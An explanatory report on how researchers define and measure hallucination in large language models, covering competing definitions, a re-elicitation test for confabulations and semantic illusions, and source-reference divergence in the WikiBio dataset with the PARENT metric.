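# How hallucination in large language models is defined and measured

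## Language models, sources and reference texts

A hallucination is text generated by a language model that reads well but is false or has no basis in the material it should reflect. Examples include a summary that presents a company's missed target as a success and a biography with an invented birthplace. Researchers disagree about exactly which failures count as hallucinations. This disagreement affects every published figure, because the number of hallucinations they find depends on what they compare the text with.

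### How a model produces text

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text, given the words so far. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, use the opening "So long and thanks for". Their illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the software draws one of these words at random according to its probability, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. After "all", the word "the" has a probability of 0.77, so the chance of getting "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. For a prompt x (the text a user supplies) and an output of n words, the general rule is a product:

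P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the procedure is called next-token prediction. The probability of each token depends on the prompt and the output so far, so a wrong town in the first sentence of a biography becomes part of the context for the second.

Drawing a token at random in this way is called sampling, and developers can adjust it. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside the field, describes the main control, temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. With the four probabilities above, a temperature of 0.5 raises "all" to 0.58 and cuts "that" to 0.02, while a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.35 and 0.15. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, removes the randomness but can still produce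 errors, because the most probable token may be wrong.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the model receives a very large body of text and, at each position, predicts the token that follows. The training program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows, which Barolo describes as the model's "surprise". If the next word was "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, about 0.8; if it was "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, about 2.5. The program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the loss, and repeats.

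Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller set of chosen examples. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document every stage of training for a family of models whose data and code are public. They pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen skills such as mathematics, coding and question answering, and then on long documents. Next they fine-tuned the models on example responses, applied preference tuning on contrasting pairs of responses, and finally used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones. Older systems for summarising documents or describing tables had a simpler second stage, in which developers fine-tuned them on documents or tables, each paired with a text that a person had written to go with it.

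The pretraining loss depends only on which token a person wrote next, not on whether the sentence is true. Barolo gives the example of a model that, after "The study found that", assigns 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students". All four words are grammatical, but which one is right depends on a study that may not be in the prompt.

Prediction does teach a model facts, however. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model learns something about the world by filling the gap in "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", and that a good model will continue a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* with "Charles" and then "Darwin". When many people have written down the same fact, the likely continuation is also the true one. A minor musician's birthplace is harder to predict. The sentence still needs a town, so the model spreads its probability over towns,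 and the sentence reads equally well whichever one it samples. Later training can counter this. Reinforcement learning in Olmo 3, for example, rewards correct answers where a program can check them, as in mathematics and code, but the model is already largely fluent before that stage begins.

Parametric knowledge is the information a model has stored in its weights during training. When the prompt contains only a question, the model has no other information to rely on. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, a plausible answer, when the prize went to Jon Fosse. Parametric knowledge also extends only to the date when the training data ends. Barolo notes that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had training data only up to September 2024.

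Retrieval is the usual remedy. A search program finds documents related to the question, and the software adds their text to the prompt. However, the sampling procedure does not force the output to agree with that text. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia. The retrieved document describes Freedonia as a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film, with no real capital, but the output names the capital as Freedstadt.

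A model can also abstain, which means it declines to answer or outputs a reply such as "I don't know". A next-token predictor assigns a probability to that reply, as it does to any other string of tokens, and training can raise or lower that probability.

### Four things to compare an output with

A *source* is the document, table or record that an output should reflect. The source depends on the task. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) lists the input document for summarisation, non-linguistic data for table description, and the earlier conversation or supplied background knowledge for dialogue. A *reference* is the human-written text that a dataset pairs with a source, as a training target or a standard for scoring outputs. In this report, "reference" never means a citation. Outputs can also be compared with the *training data* and with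 the *world*.

An invented example shows how far these can come apart. Suppose the source is this record of a jazz musician who does not exist:

- Name: Nell Orrock
- Born: 1931, Leith
- Instrument: clarinet
- Genre: jazz
- First album: *Low Water* (1958)

The dataset pairs the record with this reference: "Nell Orrock (1931–2004) was a jazz clarinettist born in Leith." Suppose also that the record gives the wrong date for *Low Water*, which came out in 1959. The rest of the record is right, and Orrock did die in 2004. The model's training data included two pages about her, an obituary with the correct year of death and album date and a fan page that wrongly gave her birthplace as Glasgow. Three models now describe the record.

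- Output A: "Nell Orrock, a jazz clarinettist born in Leith, released Low Water in 1958."
- Output B: "Nell Orrock (1931–2004) was a jazz clarinettist."
- Output C: "Nell Orrock was a jazz clarinettist born in Glasgow."

| Detail to check | Source | Reference | Training data | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: album in 1958 | supports it | does not mention it | obituary contradicts it | false |
| B: death in 2004 | does not mention it | supports it | obituary supports it | true |
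| C: birth in Glasgow | contradicts it | contradicts it | fan page supports it | false |

No two columns of the table agree in every row. A is faithful, meaning it contains only what its source supports, but it is wrong. B is true, but a reader could not infer the year of death from the record alone. C repeats a claim from a page in the model's training data, but it is still the worst of the three on most counts. Whether B contains a hallucination depends on the definition, so people who agree on every cell of the table can still disagree about it.

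The reference also contains a year of death that the record lacks. Source-reference divergence occurs when, as here, a reference includes information that cannot be inferred from the source. Ji and colleagues trace much of it to researchers building large datasets by pairing existing texts and tables that were not written to match. Training on such a pair pushes the model to produce the unsupported year, and scoring against the reference rewards the model for doing so.

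The four comparisons also differ in difficulty. A dataset comes with its references, so comparing an output with them is easy. Comparing it with the source takes a careful reader or a program that can replace one. Outsiders often can't check the training data because, as Barolo notes, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually keep its detailed composition private. Comparing an output with the world is the hardest. Orrock's true dates are known only because the example stipulates them, and real studies have to rely on an encyclopedia or a search engine instead.

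### Overlap scores and entailment

For years the standard automatic scores compared outputs with references by counting shared words. BLEU, from machine translation, measures precision, the share of the output's words and of its two-, three- and four-word runs that also occur in the reference. It also penalises outputs that are shorter than the reference. ROUGE, from summarisation, is a family of scores best known for measuring recall, the share of the reference's words or word runs that occur in the output.

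The Orrock reference has eleven words, counting each year as a word, and each of the three outputs matches eight of them. All three therefore have a single-word recall of 8/11, or 0.73. Their precision is 8/8 for B, 8/9 for C, which has the wrong city, and 8/13 for A. A scores lowest because the reference does not mention the album, even though A is the only output that the record fully supports. Neither calculation uses the source. Real scores use longer word runs and average over many examples, which helps with judging fluency and general content, but a wrong city still counts as only one word.

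Entailment is closer to what a careful reader checks. A text, called the premise, entails a second text, the hypothesis, if a person who accepts the premise would reasonably conclude that the hypothesis is true. An entailment model is a classifier that takes the two texts and typically returns one of three labels: entailed, contradicted or neutral. If the premise is the Orrock record written out in sentences, a perfect classifier would label A entailed, B neutral and C contradicted. If the premise is the reference instead, A becomes neutral and B entailed. The researcher therefore has to choose which text to use as the premise. Real classifiers also make mistakes, so researchers need to check their labels against human judgments.

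### How the word reached chatbots

The essay *Why “Hallucination”?* (Pearson, 2024) traces two rather different histories of the term "hallucination" in computing, one in text processing and the other in work on images. The history in text processing goes back at least to Tait's 1982 Cambridge dissertation, *Automatic summarising of English texts*. Tait wrote of the "hallucination of matches" in an earlier program, FRUMP, which found the kind of story it was programmed to look for "regardless of what the input text actually says". He thought such a program should probably produce no analysis and indicate that it could not process the text, which is an early argument for abstention.

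In image processing, the word first described something useful. Pearson cites a 1985 thesis by Eric Mjolsness, who used it for producing clean fingerprint-like patterns from random input, as a step towards cleaning up real prints. In *Hallucinating Faces*, Baker and Kanade (2000) described a program designed to fill in plausible detail when enlarging small pictures of faces four to eight times in each direction. They wrote that the additional pixels "are, in effect, hallucinated". Ji and colleagues recount that vision researchers later also applied the word to errors in which captioning and detection systems reported objects that were not in the picture.

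The unfavourable sense became prominent through work on machine translation. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used the word for translations "completely untethered from the source material" and showed that many common translation system designs could produce them. Such failures are extreme, and *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) describes them as substantially rarer than hallucinations in summarisation and question answering, and hard to observe at all on clean input. Researchers in neighbouring fields applied the word to milder faults but still judged output against its source. Several of the 2019 and 2020 definitions collected in *AI Hallucinations* (2024) concern fluent text that is unfaithful to its source or input.

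Chatbots weakened the link between the term and a supplied source text. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and newspapers were soon explaining "hallucination" to the public. Grammarphobia (2023), a language blog, quotes a *New York Times* article of 10 January 2023 in which a chatbot might tell a user that Mark Twain's jumping frog could also talk. "A.I. researchers call this generation of untruths 'hallucination'", the newspaper explained. The user in that example has supplied no document, and the statement counts as a hallucination because it is untrue or, since the frog is fictional, because it misreports Twain's story. Liu and colleagues find the same change in the research literature, where many recent papers apply the word to any fluent statement that is factually wrong, often without specifying what body of knowledge they judge it against.

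## What counts as a hallucination

Researchers often disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Suppose a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives, and the model answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. Liu and colleagues point out that a summarisation researcher might call this answer a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher who works on factual questions might not, because it is true. *AI Hallucinations* reports on a search of fourteen databases for definitions of the term, which found no consistent usage.

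Most definitions of hallucination are versions of four ideas: text that its source does not support, false text, false text stated with confidence, and text with no basis in either the training data or the prompt.

### Text the source does not support

Ji and colleagues define hallucination as "generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", a definition that many later papers repeat. They distinguish two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. In one of their examples, the source reports that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the output gives the year as 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. The same source passage mentions that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have begun, and a second output adds that China has started them. An annotation study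 of XSum, a dataset of news summaries, popularised the two terms.

An extrinsic hallucination can be true, and Ji and colleagues accept that it may even supply useful background. But they note that most researchers treat it with caution because nobody can check it against the source. Researchers tolerate more invention in open-ended chat, where the model also has to be engaging, than in summaries or descriptions of tables, which should stay close to their source. Ji and colleagues also apply the term to a real person's email address that a model reproduces from its training data, since the address was not in the source.

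Some researchers define faithfulness as the opposite of hallucination, and factuality as agreement with the world. Some earlier researchers took the source itself as the standard of fact, which makes a "factual" summary the same thing as a faithful one. Others now use the distinction to divide hallucinations into two kinds. In *HalluScore*, a benchmark of 827 Arabic questions, Alansari and Luqman (2026) call an output a factual hallucination if it contradicts verifiable knowledge, and a faithfulness hallucination if the input does not support it, even when it is correct.

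### False text

When the user supplies no document, researchers must judge the output against something else. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, define hallucination to include three kinds of conflict. An output can conflict with the user's input, as when a summary changes a friend's name from Hill to Lucas. It can conflict with the model's own earlier text, as when a passage about the basketball commissioner Adam Silver starts calling him Stern. It can also conflict with facts about the world, as when it names the wrong mother for King Afonso II of Portugal.

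Zhang and colleagues also put statements that nobody can verify in the last group. They chose this rule because it is clear and easy to apply, and they acknowledge that others reject it. An idea for a research paper, for instance, can't be verified, but it isn't an error. They class the answer "Sorry, I don't know" as under-informativeness, which they treat as a different problem.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) gives the broadest version of the definition, set in a simplified formal world where a function f assigns exactly one correct output f(s) to every input string s. A model hallucinates if, at every point in its training, it gives the wrong output for at least one input. Abstaining counts as wrong unless f(s) is "I don't know". This definition is useful for proving limits on all models but of little use for comparing them, since every real model gets something wrong.

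Liu and colleagues try to fit the competing definitions into one template. An evaluator specifies a world to judge against, such as a document, a database or the current state of a web page, along with which part of that world the model can see and which information takes precedence in a conflict. Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. Under this template, the Holmes dispute is about whether to judge claims against the supplied passage or the real world. The template also covers actions. If a payment page has a "Confirm Payment" button but no "Submit" button, a model that tries to click "Submit" has hallucinated a button.

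The template handles intrinsic hallucinations better than extrinsic ones. A statement that the source does not mention counts as unknown, so it is not a hallucination. An evaluator could avoid this by stipulating that the source is complete, so that anything it omits is false. But then the claim that Nell Orrock, the invented clarinettist in the earlier example, died in 2004 would be false just because her record does not mention her death.

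Liu and colleagues also want to reserve "hallucination" for errors that come from a wrong internal picture of the world. They exclude errors that occur because training rewarded the model for answering confidently when it was uncertain. However, their formal test uses only the claims in the output, so it can't distinguish the two kinds of error when they produce the same sentence.

### Confident false text

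Some definitions only count false statements that are made confidently. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance on generative AI from the US standards agency, uses the word "confabulation" for "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. It also applies the term to outputs that diverge from the prompt or contradict the model's earlier statements.

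Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue for a strict definition in which every hallucination is a confident error, because a false answer without a caveat such as "I'm not sure" gives readers no warning to check it. They count a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. This test depends only on wording, so a model that assigns a town a 10% probability of being correct and then names it without a hedge has still given a confident answer.

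Liu and colleagues agree that better-calibrated confidence would reduce hallucinations, but they think it would not solve the whole problem. If a model's picture of a web page is missing a button that exists, the model may correctly report uncertainty about how to proceed. This avoids a false statement, but the task still fails.

### Text with no basis in the training data or prompt

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination by the information the model had access to. It gives new meanings to two terms used in the earlier survey led by Ji. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and an intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input.

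Bang and colleagues do not call an outdated answer a hallucination if it agrees with the model's training data. In one example, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 answers that the most recent Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. That was wrong by December 2024, because Paris had hosted the 2024 Games, but they do not count it as a hallucination. In another example, the prompt includes a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is true, but it is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

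The main argument for this definition is that the two problems need different remedies. A model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, without gaining knowledge, while retrieval can correct an outdated fact. Bang and colleagues also argue that judging truth requires an outside authority, which people may dispute, whereas the training data and the prompt are fixed.

Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, however, so Bang and colleagues use substitutes. They write some questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on, and others about things that do not exist, such as an invented Hong Kong bookstore. A more basic problem is that a false statement does not count as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, and text from the web supports many falsehoods.

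### Six test cases

The Orrock example shows where the definitions differ. Output A dates her first album to 1958 instead of 1959, repeating an error in the record. Output B adds her correct year of death, which is missing from the record but appears in an obituary in the training data. Output C gives her birthplace as Glasgow instead of Leith, repeating an error from a fan page.

Suppose also that she died in Edinburgh, which no page in the training data mentions. The obituary reports that a museum in Leith displays her clarinet, but the museum gave the instrument away after the training data ended. The model produces three more outputs:

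- Output D, when a user supplies the record and asks where she died: "I'm not sure, but she may have died in Dundee."
- Output E, when a user without the record asks where her clarinet is: "It is on display at a museum in Leith."
- Output F, when a user supplies the record and asks for a story about her set on the Moon: "Nell Orrock lifted her clarinet and played to the empty craters."

| Is it a hallucination? | Unsupported by the source | False | Confidently false | No basis in training data or prompt |
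|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: false record repeated | no | yes | yes | no |
| B: true detail absent from the record | yes, extrinsic | no | no | unclear |
| C: record contradicted | yes, intrinsic | yes | yes | yes |
| D: hedged wrong guess | if the guess is a claim | if the guess is a claim | no | if the guess is a claim |
| E: outdated fact | no source to compare | yes | yes | no |
| F: requested fiction | only if read as fact | only if read as fact | only if read as fact | only if read as fact |

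C is the only output that counts as a hallucination under all four definitions, and this depends on the record being in the prompt. Without the record, the fan page would support Glasgow, and C would no longer be a hallucination under Bang and colleagues' definition.

Under their definition, it is unclear whether B is a hallucination. The obituary supports the year of death, so B is not an extrinsic hallucination in their sense. But they describe intrinsic hallucinations as including content "not supported by the original input", and the record does not support the year, so B could count as intrinsic.

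For D, the result depends on how the evaluator turns the output into claims. Liu and colleagues warn against treating "X is likely true" as "X is true". They would exclude vague hedges from their definition and judge only definite ones, such as "70% likely". A checker that drops the hedge and tests "Orrock died in Dundee" would record a falsehood that the output did not assert.

In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that existing benchmarks count every departure from the expected answer as a defect, even when the user asked for invention, as in F. They propose asking instead whether the prompt permits the invention. Under that test, if the user had asked for a story consistent with the record, the Moon would still be fine but a trumpet would not.

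Tang and colleagues gave 79 models the same 80 tasks and scored each output for imagination and unsupported content. On all 55 tasks where the scores varied enough to compare, more imaginative outputs tended to contain less unsupported content, with a median rank correlation of −0.63. The imagination scores are based partly on staying within the prompt's limits, which makes a negative correlation more likely. But the researchers controlled for shared components when they compared subtypes of imagination with subtypes of unsupported content, and 22 of the 23 correlations that passed all their checks were negative.

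### What researchers have been measuring

Kim and colleagues examined which of these definitions researchers use. They collected all 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences (ICML, NeurIPS, ICLR, ACL and EMNLP) between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 36 (40%) define a hallucination as any factual error and 32 (35%) as a confident or plausible error. Another 19 (21%) define it as output unfaithful to its source, and 4 (4%) as output that contradicts itself.

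Only 23% of the papers both use one of the two factual definitions and treat hallucination as distinct from uncertainty. Some of these only acknowledge the difference and don't build it into their methods.

Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 researchers who had each been first author on a hallucination paper, before showing them any hypotheses. Of these, 23 thought hallucination should be kept separate from uncertainty, but only 4 reported having done so in their own work. When asked which distinctions matter most, 19 chose the one between a model lacking a piece of knowledge and having it but misapplying it. The sample was small and made up of volunteers, but a few different answers would not close the gap between 23 and 4.

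### The re-elicitation test

To separate missing knowledge from misapplied knowledge, Kim and colleagues ask the same question again in many ways. They vary the wording, the instructions and the decoding settings, without adding hints. Each response is correct, expresses uncertainty or commits to a wrong answer. If the response to the original prompt is not correct, the question gets one of three labels:

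- *Semantic illusion*: at least one variant produces a correct answer.
- *Expressed uncertainty*: no variant produces a correct answer, and at least one response expresses uncertainty.
- *Confabulation*: every response commits to a wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues count semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. In the Orrock example, a model without the record produces a semantic illusion if it dates *Low Water* to 1958 when asked "When did it come out?" but to 1959 when asked "What year was it released?" If it answers 1958 to every version of the question, the error is a confabulation.

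The labels are fairly stable. About ten paraphrases give nearly the same labels as the full set of 30, with an agreement of about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Across different decoding settings, the tested Llama model's responses had identical wording only 34% of the time, but their labels agreed 85% of the time.

Whether an error counts as a confabulation or a semantic illusion depends on which prompts the researchers try, as Kim and colleagues stress. An extra paraphrase can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion by producing a correct answer, and further paraphrases can't reverse this. The share of confabulations is therefore an upper limit on how much knowledge is out of reach.

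Some questions labeled semantic illusions may be ones the model answered correctly only by luck. One model answered the typical question with this label correctly on only 17% of its paraphrases, and the other on 13%. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases did not give the answer away, but a model could still guess correctly, especially where few answers are plausible.

A single instruction can also change the mix of errors. At first, 36% of the errors were confabulations, 62% were semantic illusions and 2% expressed uncertainty. Kim and colleagues then added a variant that included the instruction "If uncertain, say: I don't know". Confabulations fell to 4% of the errors, semantic illusions stayed about the same at 64%, and expressions of uncertainty rose to 32%.

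The test labels a question by all its responses together, so the label may not match the response the user saw. A model may give a confident wrong answer to the original prompt, but if it never answers correctly and outputs "I don't know" once, the test labels the question expressed uncertainty. If the original response is "I don't know" and a paraphrase of the prompt produces the right answer, the formal rule labels the question a semantic illusion, and so a hallucination, even though the user saw nothing false. Neither result fits the definition of a hallucination as a confident error.

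### Fourteen methods re-evaluated

Kim and colleagues used the labels to re-evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They ran the methods on two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with short factual questions and no supporting documents.

Semantic illusions and confabulations differed most clearly in how often methods corrected them. Methods that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 2% to 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations, which was still lower than their rate for semantic illusions. This suggests that the added text often did not contain the missing fact.

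Seven uncertainty-based detectors gave their highest average hallucination score, 0.61 out of 1, to expressed uncertainty, compared with 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions. A detector can therefore look effective partly because it flags answers like "I don't know". When the variants included the uncertainty instruction, the detectors missed an average of 50% of the remaining confabulations and 36% of semantic illusions. The standard deviations across methods were 34 and 25 percentage points, larger than the gap between these averages, so not every detector missed more confabulations than semantic illusions.

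Methods that look for uncertain wording were best at detecting expressed uncertainty and worst at detecting confabulations, which contain no such wording. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that use the model's internal states did best on confabulations.

An obvious objection is that errors that survive rephrasing are bound to be hard to correct, so the result follows from how the errors were labeled. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods received only the original question, and that the same gap appears for methods that do no rephrasing. That is a reasonable answer for trivia questions, but the experiment did not include summaries or other tasks where the prompt includes a source document containing the right answer.

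### Confabulation, fabrication and bullshit

Other researchers want to replace the word. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus. Ji and colleagues argue that the comparison is apt because hallucinated text, like an unreal perception, is hard to tell from the real thing. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that language models have no sensory experiences, so they cannot mistake one for reality. They prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for producing false details without recognising them as false, though they concede that it is less familiar and less evocative.

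*Confabulation* (2024) lists two further reasons people give for this choice. The word carries less stigma for people with mental illness, and it does not suggest an intention to deceive. But it still comes from psychiatry and compares software to a patient. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, a 2026 psychiatry paper, finds the resemblance mainly in observable behaviour, since both people and models fill gaps with coherent text. The mechanisms differ because a language model has no memory of past experiences to reconstruct.

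"Fabrication" is an ordinary word that fits an invented court case or citation well, and Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which about 40% of researchers preferred it. But it fits badly when nobody made the error up, as with the outdated location of Orrock's clarinet, and it can imply intent. A footnote in the NIST guidance mentions the complaint that both "fabrication" and "hallucination" attribute human characteristics to software, though "confabulation", the term the guidance uses, is open to the same complaint.

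In 2024, the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater proposed the term "bullshit" instead of "hallucination", arguing that language models are indifferent to truth. Their term avoids implying faulty perception, but it is too broad as a label for errors. If it describes how a model produces text, it applies equally to true and false outputs, so nobody could use it to calculate an error rate.

People who keep the term "hallucination" mostly do so because it is established. Liu and colleagues consider a ban unrealistic, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, think the term's wide adoption shows that it points to something important. But its meaning is still not settled. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes an audit of 103 language-processing papers and a survey of 171 practitioners, which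 found shifting definitions and a gap between how researchers define hallucination and how users experience it.

"Confabulation" already has the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues use it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines which tokens the software samples. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word in much the same way.

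Kim and colleagues would call the sotorasib error a semantic illusion, because the model sometimes answers correctly. They count a misconception that the model repeats every time as a confabulation, while Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude it. Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers. The two meanings of "confabulation" overlap only for answers that vary from one attempt to the next and are wrong every time.

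## Source-reference divergence in the WikiBio biographies

Source-reference divergence is common in real data. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) studied it in WikiBio, a dataset of Wikipedia biographies often used to train and score programs that describe tables. Most of the references they checked contained information that a model could not get from the source, which they describe as hallucination in the reference itself.

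### A definition

Let s be a source, r its reference and g a model's output. Each text makes a number of separate statements.

- r diverges from s if a reader could not infer at least one statement in r from s.
- g is unfaithful to s if a reader could not infer at least one statement in g from s.

The two conditions differ only in which text they apply to. Neither depends on whether the statements are true, and neither compares g with r. An output can therefore match its reference word for word and still be unfaithful.

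This definition gives a yes or no for each reference, so a biography with one extra date counts the same as one with a whole career that the table omits. Mahapatra and Garain (2024), in *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation*, use a graded measure instead:

div(s, r) = 1 − (distinct words in both s and r) / (distinct words in either)

In the Orrock example, the record has 15 distinct words, including the field names, and the reference has 11. They share six (Nell, Orrock, 1931, jazz, born and Leith), so there are 20 distinct words in all and the divergence is 1 − 6/20, or 0.70. Deleting "2004", the one unsupported fact, lowers the divergence only to 0.68. Most of the divergence comes from words like "was" and from facts in the record that the reference leaves out, such as the album. The measure is easy to compute for thousands of examples, but it counts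 omissions and differences in wording along with unsupported additions.

### Where divergence comes from

Source-reference divergence can arise when a dataset pairs existing texts and tables that were not written to match. Ji and colleagues call this heuristic data collection, and WikiBio is their main example.

Divergence also arises in tasks where writers naturally add what they know. Ji and colleagues note that in open-ended conversation, a good reply may include an opinion or a relevant fact missing from the supplied material. Even people hired to describe a table make such additions. Mahapatra and Garain point out that annotators differ in background knowledge and in how they read the data. They show a reference from WikiTableText, a dataset of manually described Wikipedia tables, that includes the phrase "fun game" although the table contains no such judgment. Better pairing of sources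 and references would not remove these additions. Researchers would have to give the writers stricter instructions or check the results.

### How WikiBio pairs infoboxes with sentences

In *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain*, Lebret, Grangier and Auli (2016) built WikiBio from the English Wikipedia of September 2015. They took all 728,321 articles on the list of Wikipedia's biography project that had an infobox, the panel of facts beside the text. They used each article's infobox as the source and its first sentence as the reference. They used 80% of the pairs for training and split the rest evenly between validation and testing.

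The average infobox has about 20 fields and 53 tokens. The average first sentence has 26 tokens, of which only 9.5 also occur in the infobox. A model cannot copy the other 16.5 from the infobox, but not all of them are divergent, since they include punctuation, words like "was" and words that a reader could infer.

*Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical example. The infobox for Kian Emadi lists his name, discipline (track), type (sprinter), and professional team and years. The reference is "kian emadi (born 29 july 1992) is a british track cyclist". The infobox supports the name and occupation but lacks his birth date and nationality.

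A reference can also contradict its source. Lebret and colleagues noticed that the first sentence of Frederick Parker-Rhodes's article gives his birth month as March, while the infobox gives another month. They suggest that someone edited one part of the article and not the other. Their models lost points for copying the dates from the infobox, even though the infobox was their source.

The same example shows what models of that period wrote when the infobox did not state a fact directly. Parker-Rhodes was a scientist, but no field lists this as his occupation. An older statistical model called him an English cricketer, and a simple version of the neural model said he was an Australian rules footballer who had played for Carlton. The best version used information from the whole infobox and called him a British computer scientist. It scored 34.7 out of 100 on BLEU, compared with 19.8 for the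 statistical model.

Lebret and colleagues acknowledged that their training method penalized a wrong nationality no more than a wrong "a" or "the". They called for a way to evaluate factual accuracy beyond BLEU and ROUGE. *Generating Descriptions from Structured Data Using a Bifocal Attention Mechanism* (2018) introduced French and German versions of the dataset, with 170,000 and 50,000 examples, built by the same pairing procedure.

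### How many references add information

Dhingra and colleagues asked three crowd workers to judge whether each reference contained only information that a reader could infer from its table. The majority judged that 62% of the references contained additional information. The table may still support most of what these references say, since any unsupported detail makes a reference divergent.

The workers often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.30. If individual workers used the two labels about as often as the majority did, two workers gave the same answer for about 67% of references, compared with 53% expected by chance. Dhingra and colleagues found that workers sometimes differed over what could reasonably be inferred. For example, if a table lists only Seattle as a man's birthplace, some readers will accept "American" and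 others will not. Later papers usually repeat the 62% without the kappa, but a stricter or looser rule for inference could change that figure considerably. It is safer to conclude that divergence is very common in WikiBio than to rely on the exact percentage.

A separate experiment compared the references with the outputs of 16 models. Dhingra and colleagues took 1,100 tables, showed workers two descriptions of the same table at a time and asked which was better. About 500 workers made 8,800 comparisons. The researchers then converted the wins and losses into a score for each system, on a scale where only the differences matter:

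| System | Human score |
|---|---|
| Pointer-generator network, which can copy words from the table | 0.40 |
| Human-written references | 0.20 |
| Neural model with attention | −0.12 |
| Fixed template | −0.19 |
| Basic neural model | −0.28 |

Workers ranked the best model's output above the original Wikipedia text, largely because of the instructions they were given. They had to weigh naturalness, faithfulness and informativeness, and to count against a sentence any information that was not in the table, "even if it is true/valuable". For example, the reference for the disc jockey Chris Fortier says that he co-founded and owns Fade Records, which his table does not mention. This detail is useful in an encyclopedia but counts as a fault under these rules. The ranking therefore shows that the references are poor standards for this task, but not that the model wrote better biographies.

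### Three descriptions of Michael Dahlquist

Divergent references also distort scores. Dhingra and colleagues illustrate this with the infobox of Michael Dahlquist, a drummer who was born in Seattle, Washington, in 1965 and died in Skokie, Illinois, in 2005. The reference and three invented outputs all start with his name, his dates and "was a drummer", and differ only in how they end. The reference ends "in the Seattle band Silkworm", but the infobox does not mention a band.

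| Ending of the output | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in the California band Grateful Dead" | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| nothing further | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| "from Seattle, Washington" | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

The Grateful Dead output is the worst because it invents the subject's membership in the band. The Seattle output is the best because it is correct and gives more information than the short one. BLEU ranks the Grateful Dead output first because "in the" and "band" match the reference, and ROUGE ranks the Seattle output last. Only PARENT, the score Dhingra and colleagues propose, ranks the outputs correctly.

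### How PARENT works

PARENT stands for "Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table". An n-gram is a run of n words. The method first estimates w(x), the probability that the table supports an n-gram x. The simpler version, PARENT-W, uses the share of words in x that appear in the table as field names or values. For example, "Washington" has w = 1, "Silkworm" has w = 0, and "Seattle band" has w = 0.5.

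A second version, PARENT-C, also gives credit to words that tend to occur in references when a certain word is in the table, which helps with paraphrases. But it learns these associations from the dataset's own pairs of tables and references, so it may also give credit to information that divergent references often add.

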